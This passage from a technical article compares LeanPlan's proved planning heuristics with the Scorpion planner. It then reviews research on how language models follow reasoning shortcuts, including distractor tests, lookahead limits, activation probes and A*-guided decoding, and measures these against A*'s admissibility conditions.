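| Transport (delivering packages) | 14 | 17 |
| **Competition domains** | **281** | **221** |
| Orrery (aligning coupled wheels) | 20 | 18 |
| Cisterns (moving water between tanks) | 25 | 26 |
| Qubit Routing (arranging a quantum computation) | 22 | 7 |
| **New domains** | **67** | **51** |

More than two thirds of LeanPlan's lead in the competition domains comes from Spanner, where a worker walks along a one-way path to a gate with loose nuts, picking up spanners that each work only once. With three loose nuts, one spanner in hand and four steps to go, the heuristic adds three repairs, two more pick-ups and four steps to get 9. If only one more spanner lies ahead, the worker can't finish, so the planner discards the state. Without Spanner, LeanPlan still leads by 209 to 191.

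LeanPlan's advantage was largest on big tasks. Of the 595 competition tasks with more objects than any training task in their domain, LeanPlan solved 53 and Scorpion 13. The heuristics must account for this, because when both planners searched without heuristics, LeanPlan took about 1.5 times as long on the same tasks and solved 154 to Scorpion's 157. An independent program confirmed that every plan was valid, and whenever several planners solved the same task, their plans had the same length.

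LeanPlan lost in five domains, by one to three tasks. In Sokoban, its heuristic ignores how boxes obstruct one another, which Scorpion's simplified tasks partly capture. In Transport, its heuristic estimates driving as either the longest drive any one package needs or the number of places to visit, whichever is larger, so it can miss much of the driving for the other packages.

The lift example suggests a reason for the loss in Miconic. Suppose there are ten separate pairs of floors, each with two passengers who want to swap floors. The lift has to visit one floor of each pair twice, so the true cost is 70, but the formula gives 60. Helmert and Röger's experiments with Gripper showed that even an error of 1 can force A* to expand about half of all the states.

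In Cisterns, the certificate rejected three test tasks, the only rejections among the 1,170. Those tasks broke an assumption that every training task had satisfied, so the proof didn't cover them and LeanPlan counted them as unsolved. Scorpion solved one of the three, which accounts for its entire lead in that domain. A more varied training set might have exposed the problem earlier, because the controller would then have rejected the heuristic.

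On average, the agent took 70 minutes, tried about ten versions of the heuristic and cost $17.30 per domain. This is a one-time cost because new tasks need no further calls to the model. The experiments used one model and only one run per domain, so it isn't clear how much the heuristics' quality would vary between runs.

A planner can also prove that an individual plan is the shortest, without any theorem about the domain. In *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025) modified A* so that, as it searches, it writes a proof that an independent program can check. The proof consists of inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1, and the heuristic's reasoning has to be expressible in this form. The planner has to produce a new proof for every task, with what they describe as modest overhead, but the method needs no assumptions about the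 rest of the domain. It can also prove that a task has no solution, which LeanPlan's theorems can't do.

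## Finding out which heuristics a language model uses

LeanPlan's lift heuristic fits on one line, so anyone can see what it counts. But when a language model solves a problem in its chain of thought, any shortcut it follows is somewhere in its billions of adjustable values, and the steps it writes down may not mention the shortcut. Researchers look for shortcuts by changing a problem and recording how the model's behaviour changes, or by examining the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes a text.

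### Planting a distractor

A distractor is an irrelevant piece of information that fits a suspected shortcut. If a model uses it more often than an equally irrelevant sentence that doesn't fit, the model is probably following the shortcut.

Aoki and colleagues ran this test on four models of the 2023 generation: Google's PaLM 2, Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They showed each model four worked examples and asked it to solve problems in as few steps as possible. The first set had 76 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. In one of them, James runs 3 sprints of 60 metres, 3 times a week, and the question is how far he runs in a week. Each problem had four versions, with one added sentence in each:

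- In the baseline version, the sentence is about someone else, such as "Alice decides to run 6 sprints 2 times a week". It can be anywhere except at the beginning.
- In the name-overlap version, the same sentence is about "James's mother", so it shares a name with the question.
- In the early-position version, the baseline sentence is closer to the beginning.
- In the negation version, the sentence contains "not", as in "James doesn't have 6 apples". Aoki and colleagues expected models to avoid it.

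They counted a distractor as used if its numbers appeared in the chain of thought. For a second set of problems, artificial four-step stories like the one about Peggy, Walter and Judy, they looked for the distractor's name instead. The table shows the percentage of problems in which each model used the distractor.

| Model and problems | Baseline | Name overlap | Early position | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
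| PaLM 2, GSM8K | 18.4 | 57.9 | 19.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 2, GSM8K | 43.2 | 69.7 | 50.0 | 14.5 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 35.5 | 67.1 | 36.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 21.1 | 35.5 | 22.4 | 21.1 |
| PaLM 2, artificial | 10.3 | 42.3 | 12.0 | 4.3 |
| Llama 2, artificial | 32.6 | 67.7 | 33.0 | 41.7 |
| GPT-3.5, artificial | 21.0 | 15.0 | 49.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4, artificial | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The evidence for name overlap is good. It raised the rate for all four models on GSM8K, and for GPT-4 the rate rose from 21.1 to 35.5 per cent, or from 16 to 27 of the 76 problems. The evidence for position is much weaker, since the increase on GSM8K was only one problem out of 76 for PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

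The results on the artificial stories were different. GPT-3.5 used the distractor less often when the distractor shared a name with the question (15.0 per cent instead of 21.0) but more than twice as often when it came early. Llama 2 used negated sentences more often than the baseline, the opposite of what it did on GSM8K. This may be because the GSM8K version changed more than the word "not". A sentence about apples in a problem about sprints is easy to ignore because it is off the subject. Aoki and colleagues conclude that models follow these cues on average, but in some cases a cue had no effect or the reverse effect.

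Using a distractor doesn't necessarily make the answer wrong. GPT-4 solved 85.5 per cent of the baseline problems and 84.2 per cent of those with name overlap, while GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 81.6 to 64.5 per cent. GPT-4 sometimes calculated a number it didn't need, which added a step but didn't affect the answer. Researchers who record only final answers would therefore miss most of GPT-4's use of this shortcut.

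The models might also have picked up the cues from the worked examples. To check, Aoki and colleagues rewrote the examples so that the correct steps contained the cue. The rates for PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the artificial stories didn't rise noticeably, but Llama 2's use of early distractors rose from 33.0 to 93.3 per cent.

### Steps remaining and steps taken

The main experiment tested when in a solution the models follow shortcuts. It used 300 artificial five-step stories for each cue. At each step, two sentences mention the person whose number the model has just worked out. After working out Peggy's number, for example, the model has to choose between the sentence about Walter, which leads to the answer, and the one about Judy's mother, which doesn't.

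Aoki and colleagues wrote the correct steps so far into the model's output, so that an early mistake could not affect later choices. They then recorded which sentence the model used next. They divided the number of times it used the distractor by the number of times it used either of the two sentences, so a model that chose between them at random would score 0.5. They left out the first step and also the last step, which a model can recognise because it names the person in the question. This left the steps taken when four, three and two steps remained.

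The models chose the distractor more often when more steps remained, and its share was typically above 0.5. The trend was clearest for PaLM 2 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also tested on stories with eight ordinary distractors for every one that fitted the cue. When they chose a distractor, it fitted the cue more often than the one time in nine expected if they were picking irrelevant sentences at random. Aoki and colleagues conclude that language models keep track of only a limited number of future steps and follow shortcuts when the answer is further away than that.

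The experiment doesn't establish this, because every story had five steps. The fewer steps a model had remaining, the more it had already taken. With two steps remaining, for example, the text already contained three correct steps, none of which used a distractor. A model that only continued the pattern in its own text would therefore avoid the distractors more and more, without looking ahead.

Stories of different lengths would separate the two explanations.

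| Steps in the story | Steps taken | Steps remaining | If only steps remaining matter | If only steps taken matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 | reference | reference |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | more distractors | same |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | same | fewer distractors |

All the stories would need the same number of sentences and distractors. An experimenter could do this by adding unrelated people to the shorter stories. Otherwise the longer stories would also be harder to read, which alone could cause more mistakes.

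### A walk through a grid

GPT-4 already ignored nearly every distractor in the four-step stories, so tests of newer models need harder problems. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B find its way through grids with walls. OpenAI released this reasoning model in 2025, and anyone can download its parameters. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes without loops. Before each move, the model received the whole grid drawn in text symbols and chose to go up, down, left or right. Arghal and colleagues used A* with Manhattan distance to find which moves were on a shortest path.

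On average, 97.3 per cent of the moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. Every move was optimal in open grids, compared with 66.6 per cent in the mazes. Accuracy also fell roughly linearly with distance to the goal, up to about 20 steps.

This result avoids the ambiguity in the five-step stories. The prompt shows the current grid but no record of earlier moves, so the number of moves already made can't explain the decline. But distance partly reflects grid size. When grid size and wall density were held fixed, distance played a significant role only on the larger grids. The measure also counts mistakes of any kind, so it doesn't show that the model follows shortcuts more often when the goal is far away.

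Arghal and colleagues tested for one shortcut by adding a key to a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards it. In a third grid, two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model took the key in 67.3 per cent of runs and reached the goal in 71.4 per cent, compared with 75.5 per cent in the same grid without a key.

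They suggest that the model has learned from games that keys mean progress. A simpler explanation is that the prompt described keys and doors at length and told the model that it must pick up a key before it can open a door. It is also hard to say how surprising the 75 per cent is, because some non-optimal moves would lead towards the key by chance. Only about 3 per cent of moves in that grid were non-optimal, so the 75 per cent is based on few moves.

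### Reversing a cue

A cleaner test changes only the direction in which a problem's cue points. *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) does this with small networks trained from scratch. Each problem lists statements of the form "A is B", which are the arcs of a graph, and asks which of two candidate nodes can be reached from the start. The training problems had paths of three to six steps.

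In these problems, the correct candidate tended to have fewer arcs leading into it than the wrong one, a clue that the designers of the original puzzle hadn't intended. Cheng and Zhang made pairs of problems with the same solution and the same answer. In one problem of each pair, they redirected one or two irrelevant arcs to the wrong candidate, which agrees with the clue. In the other, they redirected the arcs to the correct candidate, which contradicts it. A model that follows the path should do equally well on both.

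One network answered immediately, and another first processed six blank "pause" symbols. Both were much less accurate when the clue was misleading. A third network, which wrote a chain of thought, was hardly sensitive to this clue but followed a similar one at the first step, where it preferred successors with few incoming and many outgoing arcs. All three did well on paths as long as those in training and poorly on paths of seven to twelve steps. The third did worst, although its training had included step-by-step solutions.

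Two other networks did latent reasoning, in which a model feeds its internal state back into itself several times before it answers, without turning it into words. These networks were much less sensitive to both clues and did best on the longer paths. They had only four layers and a single task, so the ranking may not hold for large models. Researchers can use the same method on any problem whose clues they can reverse.

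### How far ahead reasoning models can search

A model may avoid every known shortcut and still fail because a problem requires it to look too far ahead. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with problems whose lookahead can be set exactly. The paper defines lookahead as the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to determine the correct first step, where each round moves one step further from the start.

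Suppose arcs lead from node 5 to nodes 3 and 4, from 3 to 6, and from 4 to 1, and the task is to get from 5 to 6. Looking one step ahead shows only that 3 and 4 are available. Looking two steps ahead shows that 3 leads to 6, so choosing between them requires a lookahead of 2. In a chain, where every node has one successor, the lookahead is 1 however long the chain is, because there is never a choice.

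On an older test of finding paths in graphs, the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 scored 99 and 96 per cent, but Rameshkumar and colleagues calculated that its average lookahead was at most about 1.8. Their own problems have lookaheads from 2 to 800 and between 2 and 16 branches at the start. The reasoning models did well at short lookaheads, but their accuracy then collapsed, mostly at lookaheads of about 100 to 200, and at shorter ones when there were more branches. OpenAI's o3, which they could afford to test only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, found 10 per cent of the paths when there were two branches and none when there were more.

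They also rewrote the graphs as facts in English, such as "if someone is a cat, then they are a mammal", and asked only for the next step of a proof. Accuracy began to collapse at lookaheads between 10 and 64 and fell to near chance, about one half with two branches and one quarter with four. The model had not yet taken any steps in these problems, so only the lookahead varied. This supports Aoki and colleagues' explanation that models have trouble when the answer is far away.

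Problems with a greater lookahead also have longer lists of facts, though, which can make them harder. Finding a path through a chain requires no search, but the models still failed on the longest chains, which had up to 1,536 steps. When the arcs were listed in path order, all the models were nearly perfect, so much of the difficulty is in finding the next arc in a long, shuffled list.

R1's chains of thought support the same conclusion. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 in which R1 wrongly reported that no path existed. In 15 of them, it overlooked an arc in the list, and in the other 5 it overlooked one of the branches at the start, then searched the wrong branch correctly. R1 and o3-mini weren't running out of space either, since they rarely reached their length limits and wrote shorter chains of thought as the lookahead grew. These models are from early 2025, so the exact thresholds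 are weak evidence about current ones.

### A first choice that changes

Once R1 had overlooked the right branch, it didn't come back to it. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, looked for models that do change course. They studied Huginn, a latent-reasoning model with 3.5 billion parameters that repeatedly passes its internal state through the same four layers. During training, it was stopped after different numbers of rounds through these layers, so researchers can read off its answer after any round.

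Researchers asked the language model Huginn 260 multiple-choice questions and tracked its answers over 30 rounds. When asked what kind of animal a starfish is, with the hint that it isn't a fish, Huginn first favoured "fish" and later switched to "echinoderm". It switched from a wrong answer to the right one in 32 per cent of cases. In 72 per cent of these switches, the answer it gave up was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, as measured by a separate language model. Chance would give 33 per cent, since each question had three wrong options.

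This is the order Aoki and colleagues proposed, with a surface match first and something better later. Here, though, "first" refers to rounds of computation within one answer, not steps in a solution. Cases with a switch were 34 per cent more accurate than cases without one, which Cui and Ye take as evidence that switching helps. But the two groups contain different questions, so this is only a correlation. The new answer was correct in 52 per cent of switches, so many of the changes led from one wrong answer to another.

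### Planning without meaningful names

The larger models have improved a great deal at planning. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave language models 360 new planning tasks in PDDL, from eight domains including Blocksworld, Sokoban and the lift domain Miconic. The models had one attempt to write a complete plan for each task, without tools, and a separate program checked every plan. For comparison, three conventional planners had 30 minutes for each of the same tasks.

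Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name in the tasks with a random string. This doesn't affect a planner, but a language model loses any help it got from words such as "lift" or "board". The difference between its two scores therefore measures how much it relied on such words.

| Solver | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
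| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the best planner and lost only 6 per cent of its score with random names, whereas R1 lost 41 per cent. Some of this resilience could come from memory, because in its chains of thought Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the domains, including Sokoban and Blocksworld, from their structure alone. It never recognised the other four, but across them it solved only seven fewer tasks with random names than with normal ones, so familiar words explain little of its result.

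GPT-5 found a plan with 1,729 steps in the lift domain. This doesn't necessarily contradict the limits that Rameshkumar and colleagues measured, because a long plan can need only a short lookahead. A lift can fetch and deliver one passenger at a time, and each step of that plan is obvious. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from scratch. This always works, although it can take more moves than necessary. On Sokoban, where one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 tasks and the best planner solved 22.

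Any valid plan counted as a success, so the experiment doesn't test whether the models can find a shortest plan. Corrêa and colleagues write that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage at that task.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed how eleven language models with up to 27 billion parameters answered 1,040 planning questions of eight types in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They fitted statistical models that explain whether each answer was right by the difficulty of the question and one or more abilities of the language model. The statistical model with two abilities gave the best balance of fit and simplicity. One ability covers single steps, such as which actions are possible now and what state an action leads to. The other covers the whole space of states, such as which facts can ever become true and which must become true at some point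 in every plan.

Larger models and longer reasoning improved judgements of whether a plan was valid but barely changed judgements of which facts could be reached. Qwen3.5-27B, for instance, was right about validity in 93.1 per cent of cases but about reachability in only 56.9 per cent. Its reachability score rose to 70.0 per cent when the prompt included a complete and correct list of the reachable states and fell to 35.8 per cent when the list was false, so the model does use such a list when it has one. When it had to write a program to produce the list itself, it scored 35.4 per cent, mostly because its code described the problem wrongly.

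Telling whether a goal can be reached requires only a crude estimate of h\*, which is infinite when the goal can't be reached. The results therefore suggest that models of this size don't have a reliable estimate of the distance to a goal. Huang and colleagues didn't test the largest commercial models, which may do better.

### Reading the goal distance from a model's activations

A model could also estimate the distance without revealing the estimate in its answers. To look for such an estimate, researchers use a probe, a small model trained to predict a quantity from another model's activations. They record the activations in many runs, label them with the true distance, train the probe on some of the runs, and test it on the rest.

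Arghal and colleagues trained probes to predict the length of the shortest path to the goal, which they computed with A\*. In a 15 × 15 maze, the predictions were off by about 3 steps on average, with a best average of 2.67, but the probes accounted for only 36 to 47 per cent of the variation in distance. Their root-mean-square error was therefore only 20 to 27 per cent smaller than the error from always predicting the average distance.

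Some of that improvement could come from other information. Paths tend to be longer in larger grids, so a probe that could read only the size of the grid would already beat the average. Testing the probe on grids of a single size would rule this out. A probe with enough layers could also calculate a rough distance itself from the positions of the agent and the goal, which another probe located from the activations to within two squares on average. This second explanation is less likely because linear probes, which can do little calculation of their own, did about as well.

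Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found a clear example of such a confusion. They probed two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on their tasks, at every point of the chain of thought. One probe, which predicted the length of the chain, worked well for the smaller model on Parity, a task that asks whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. But the chain for this task goes through the list digit by digit, so its length follows from the length of the question, which is known from the start.

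Another task, Cycle, lacks this clue. The model gets a list of arcs that form either one large loop or two smaller ones, and must decide whether a path connects two of the nodes. The length of the chain depends on how far apart the nodes are, so predicting it is close to estimating h\*. On this task, the probe's predictions at the start of the chain were unreliable.

Xu and colleagues also measured how early a probe can predict the final answer. On Parity, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of about one half, no better than guessing, until the model had counted the last digit. For the smaller model, this probability then jumped from 0.51 to 0.97. On general knowledge questions, a probe could partly predict the answer much earlier, but it was less accurate than the model answering without any chain of thought. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly plan the next step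 or so, and sometimes encode rough information about the answer to an easy question in advance.

The grid study found a similar horizon. A probe that read the activations just before the model's first move predicted that move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time. The best prediction of the first five moves was exactly right 7.3 per cent of the time, far above the 0.1 per cent expected from random guessing but still only a weak sign of a plan. The model has probably worked out more than this result suggests, since several paths can be equally short and only the one it took counted as correct.

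### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

Even a perfect probe can't show that a model uses the quantity it recovers. Suppose a programmer changes A\* so that it still computes and stores h at every node, but ranks the open list by g alone. A probe of the program's memory would recover h perfectly, but h would have no influence on the search, which would now behave like Dijkstra's algorithm. To find out whether a program uses h, we have to change the stored values and see whether its behavior changes. Raising h(A) in the four-node example made A\* return a suboptimal path, but it would make no difference to the altered program.

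Language models contain information that they don't use. Huang and colleagues trained a probe to judge whether a proposed answer to a planning question was valid. The probe was right in 66 per cent of cases on average, while the models' own judgements were right in 50 per cent. In 32 per cent of cases, the probe was right and the model was wrong. The gap was largest for questions about the state that an action leads to, where the probe was right in 88 per cent of cases.

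Activation patching is a causal test that replaces some of a language model's activations while it runs. Arghal and colleagues took pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was optimal in both. They copied activations from the run on one grid into the run on the other and checked whether the model's move changed. Copying a single layer's activations changed the move in 0 of 456 trials.

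Copying all the layers at once did change the move, but only in two places: the text that describes the grid, and the last symbol before the model writes its move. Copying in the first place in effect gives the model the other grid, and copying in the second carries over the finished decision, so neither result shows that an estimate of the distance affects the choice. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the relevant information is probably spread over many layers, and they leave open whether it affects the choice.

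Even a successful test of this kind wouldn't show that the model searches as A\* does, because the probe reads the distance from the agent's current square. To choose a move by distance, the model would need to compare the distances from the neighbouring squares. A direct test would raise the estimate for one of those squares and check whether the model then avoids it.

Cheng and Zhang came closer with one of their small latent-reasoning networks, which had to answer from its internal states without rereading the problem. They made pairs of eight-step problems in which swapping the destinations of two arcs reversed the correct answer. Then they copied the network's internal state at one round from the first problem to the second and let the computation continue.

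The share of answers that matched the other problem rose by up to 70 percentage points when the swapped arcs were four steps from the start. Swaps near the start took effect in early rounds, and swaps further along the path only in later ones, as we would expect if the network searches outwards from the start. This is good evidence that the network uses its internal states to search. But the search runs forwards from the start, so it doesn't involve an estimate of the distance still to go.

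### Why a probe can't show overestimation

As with the neural heuristics, an average absolute error of 3 steps doesn't show whether an estimate is ever too high. For a probe, recording the sign of each error doesn't solve this problem either.

Suppose a model's internal estimate of the distance is always exactly 3 steps too high. A probe trained on the true distances learns to subtract 3, so its predictions are perfect. If the internal estimate is always 3 steps too low, the probe learns to add 3, and its predictions are just as good. The signed errors are 0 in both cases, although only the second estimate is admissible. Arghal and colleagues report a signed error for one of their other probes, which predicts the length of the path that the model goes on to take. Its predictions were on average 0.12 steps too low before the model reasoned and 0.12 too high afterwards. Training on the true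 lengths tends to produce an average error close to zero, whatever the model's own estimate is.

The sign has to come from a source that nobody has fitted to the right answers. The simplest way to get one is to ask the model how many steps remain from a position, compare its answer with the distance that A\* computes, and count how often the answer is too high. The model might not use the number it states, so the researcher would also have to check that its moves follow it, for example by looking at positions where following the stated numbers would lead to the wrong move.

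## Comparing the two kinds of heuristic condition by condition

Aoki and colleagues mention A\* in only one passage. They call the heuristics of language models "more or less" related to those of A\*, and add that a heuristic in A\* is a narrower concept because it concerns only the distance to the goal. Their notation also differs from the A\* literature's. Their g is the number of steps remaining, which is h\* in A\*, and their h is the list of sentences the model has used so far.

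The remark is correct as a matter of definition, but a program can turn any shortcut into an admissible heuristic function. In the story about Peggy, Walter and Judy, let h be 0 at every node that contains a fact about Judy or Judy's mother, and 1 at every other node. Each step costs 1. h is 0 at every goal, and every other node is at least one step from a goal, so h never exceeds h\*. It is also consistent, because it can't drop by more than 1 in a single step.

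With this h, A\* follows the cue at first. Once it has Peggy's number, the node that adds Judy's mother has f = 2 + 0 = 2, and the node that adds Walter has f = 2 + 1 = 3. A\* expands the mother's node and then adds Walter to it, which gives f = 3 + 0 = 3. The answer on this branch would take four steps, but the node with only Peggy and Walter is still open at f = 3. A\* expands that node before it can select the four-step answer, and it returns the three-step solution. The cue caused one or two unnecessary expansions.

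A language model that follows the same cue works out the mother's number, then Walter's, then Judy's, taking four steps. A\* does better because it counts the steps taken, keeps the Walter node available and never lets the cue count for more than one step. The one-step limit also makes the cue nearly useless to A\*, which still has to expand every node it reaches with g below C\* − 1. Whether a shortcut is safe therefore depends on both the cue and the procedure that uses it.

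### A number for each state, and whether it measures distance

Aoki and colleagues measured which of two sentences a model used next. A\* needs more than such a preference because it compares nodes from different parts of the graph. Even the Graph Traverser, which needed only a ranking, ranked all its open nodes against each other. A language model's probabilities rank only the possible next words of one text. Combined along a text, they give the cost so far (g), not an estimate of the remaining cost (h).

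A function that gives each state a number can describe some of the behaviour of language models. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had language models play four-in-a-row on a four-by-nine board. They modelled the players' moves with a formula that scores a position by its unfinished lines of pieces and by how close the pieces are to the centre. The formula is close to a heuristic function, but it estimates who is winning, not how many moves remain. The researchers chose its form and fitted its weights, so the fit doesn't show that the models compute anything like it.

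*ChainSearch* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) trained a network with 3 million parameters on number puzzles in which a player combines some of six numbers to make a target. The training examples came from a modified form of A\*, and the word BACK marked each return to an earlier state. A probe on the network's activations could partly tell whether the target was still within reach, which is a crude version of h\*. But pushing the activations in the direction that the probe had found didn't consistently improve the answers, and neither did pushing them in directions found by two other methods. The network contains the information, but there is no evidence that it uses the information to choose its steps.

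A shared name carries some information about distance. It marks the last step in stories like Judy's, so the cue is reliable one step from the answer and much less reliable before that. By Doran and Michie's measure, its rank correlation with the true distance could be positive in ordinary problems and negative where a researcher has planted a distractor. To find out, we would need to count how often, in ordinary problems, the sentence that shares a name with the question is part of a shortest solution. Distractor experiments only measure how often a model follows the cue when the cue is wrong.

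A shortcut can even be infallible on a restricted set of problems. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) uses problems about people standing in a line. Each problem lists every pair of neighbours in random order, then asks about the two people at the ends. If the only sentence about Amy puts her in front of Bob, she must be first in line, and a model can ignore the rest of the list. This shortcut fails when the question is about two people in the middle. Its safety depends on how the researchers wrote the questions, whereas an admissible estimate is safe from any starting node.

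Probes can also appear to find a distance to the goal that the model does not represent. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports probes that predict which tenth of its chain of thought a model has reached from its activations. The labels are positions in the text, so the probes may be combining the length so far with a typical total length. The paper warns that its results are not conclusive evidence that models track their progress towards an answer.

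### Errors in one direction

Admissibility depends on the direction of an error, and a preference has no such direction. Suppose a model has Peggy's number and goes on to Judy's mother instead of Walter. The true distances are 2 from the mother's node and 1 from Walter's. At least two sets of internal estimates would explain the choice:

- The estimate for the mother's node is too low, at 0, and the one for Walter's is correct.
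- The estimate for Walter's node is too high, at 3, and the one for the mother's is correct.

The model writes the same steps with either estimate, but A\* would find different solutions. With the low estimate, A\* expands the mother's node, then returns to Walter's at f = 3 and finds the three-step solution. With the high estimate, Walter's node has f = 2 + 3 = 5, so A\* reaches the four-step answer at f = 4 and stops. We can't tell from the choice alone whether a model underestimates or overestimates, so the condition doesn't apply to a shortcut until someone has measured numbers for individual states.

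### The same facts in different words

The 1968 warning about consistency concerned estimates that depend on something other than the state, such as the order in which a program discovers cities. The order of the sentences in a problem is another example. A model that gives more weight to early sentences will make different choices when the same facts are reordered.

In Jiang and Zhai's problems, reshuffling the sentences changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 percentage points. Rewording each sentence, for example from "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy", lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning effort. With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5 per cent of the original problems correctly, but it got both versions right in only 56.8 per cent of pairs.

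More reasoning nearly closed the gap for lines of up to 1,024 people, where GPT-5.4 at high effort averaged 99.9 per cent on the original wording and 99.4 per cent on the new one. With 2,048 people, it scored 94.0 and 65.0 per cent, although the researchers also presented those problems differently.

Other tasks give different results. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026), the order of the clauses significantly changed accuracy for every type of problem, and shuffling them improved it for one type. Arghal and colleagues, by contrast, rotated, reflected and transposed their grids and found no significant change in any measure of GPT-OSS-20B's performance. The model's moves seem to depend mostly on the state, apart from its attraction to useless keys. Activations may depend on order even where the answers don't. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive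 Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports models that solve such tasks but represent different orders of the same rules differently.

A\* can still work with a heuristic that depends on a problem's wording. The problem's sentences stay in the same order throughout a search, so a cue based on that order gives each node a fixed value. If the resulting estimate is admissible but inconsistent, the only harm is that A\* may have to reopen some nodes. Text that the model writes itself causes more difficulty. A chain of thought that works out Walter's number before the mother's contains the same facts as one that does the reverse, but the model may respond to the two texts differently. One node can then have two values, and the proof that A\* returns an optimal path assumes that each node has only one.

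### Alternatives, and what an error costs

When a model writes its answer one word at a time, it keeps no list of the branches it passed over, though it may still hold some information about them. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, found that models retain information about correct continuations they didn't use. But an open list also needs a rule for when to go back, which requires g and h values for both the old branch and the current one.

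In A\*, a wrong estimate makes the search slower or the path longer, but the search still reaches a goal. Some shortcuts in language models are equally harmless. A chain that includes Judy's mother can still reach the right answer, one step later.

Other distractors make models both slower and less accurate. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 points of accuracy when math problems contained distractors, and used about five times as many tokens (words or fragments of words) as standard models. The most damaging distractors gave numbers for people or things related to the subject of the question, much like Judy's mother.

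Newer models handle distractors unrelated to the question much better. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tested sixteen models with up to 27 billion parameters. Most were nearly perfect on chains of up to 128 "if P then Q" rules, and adding up to 128 irrelevant rules to a four-step chain hurt only some models. The irrelevant rules used random labels meant not to appear in the chain or the question, so the models had no shared name to follow. The experiment shows that the models can ignore unrelated rules, but it doesn't test the shortcut that Aoki and colleagues found most often.

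### Models inside a search, and models that write the heuristic

These conclusions apply to a model that works alone. When a program runs the search and the model only scores states, the program supplies g and the open list, and the main question becomes what the scores measure.

In *A\*-Decoding*, Chatziveroglou (2025) explicitly bases h on a score instead of distance, so the number of steps remaining plays no part. A separate network gives each partial solution a score r between 0 and 1, and h is 1 − r. The cost of a step is the amount by which it lowers h, or 0 if it doesn't lower h. So g is the sum of every fall in h, and f is the value of h at the start plus every rise in h since then. Suppose the start has r = 0.5. A path whose scores are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 has f = 0.5 throughout, while a path that goes to 0.9 and back to 0.8 ends with f = 0.6. Both paths end at 0.8, but the search prefers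 the first because its score never fell.

This h is consistent by construction, but it is not goal-aware, since a finished solution with a score of 0.8 still has h = 0.2. Its consistency therefore doesn't make it admissible. Many steps also have zero cost, and the program discards partial solutions when there are too many at one depth. The method therefore has to be judged by its results, which are good. It matched strong competing methods with as little as a third of the tokens, and on 500 competition problems, it raised a model with 1 billion parameters to the level of one with 70 billion.

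*A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (2025) notes that many such systems score how good a state is, often using the model's general knowledge, instead of estimating the remaining cost. It also warns that an estimate based partly on model-generated states may be too high.

A model's bad advice does less harm where g is a real cost. *LLM-Aided A\* Search in Non-Geometric Network Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to suggest waypoints in networks whose arcs all have the same cost. The search expanded about half as many nodes as A\*, and its paths cost 0.34 to 0.66 more on average. Greedy best-first search saved a similar amount of work, but its paths cost 3.92 more. Poor waypoints mostly led to extra expansions rather than worse paths. The model relied on conventional estimates for most of its saving, which rose from 15 to 49 per cent when the prompt included them.

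A heuristic that a model writes as a program and proves in Lean, as in *LeanPlan*, meets all the conditions, because the proof covers every task that passes the tests of the proof's assumptions.

| Condition | Model working alone | Model scoring states in a search | Model writing a proved heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number for each state | Only a preference among next steps, as far as anyone has shown | Yes | Yes |
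| Measures the remaining cost | For shared names, mainly near the answer | In some systems; others score quality | Yes |
| Never too high | Doesn't apply to a preference | No guarantee | Proved |
| Depends only on the state | No, also on wording and sometimes order | Not if the model reads the text of each partial solution | Yes |
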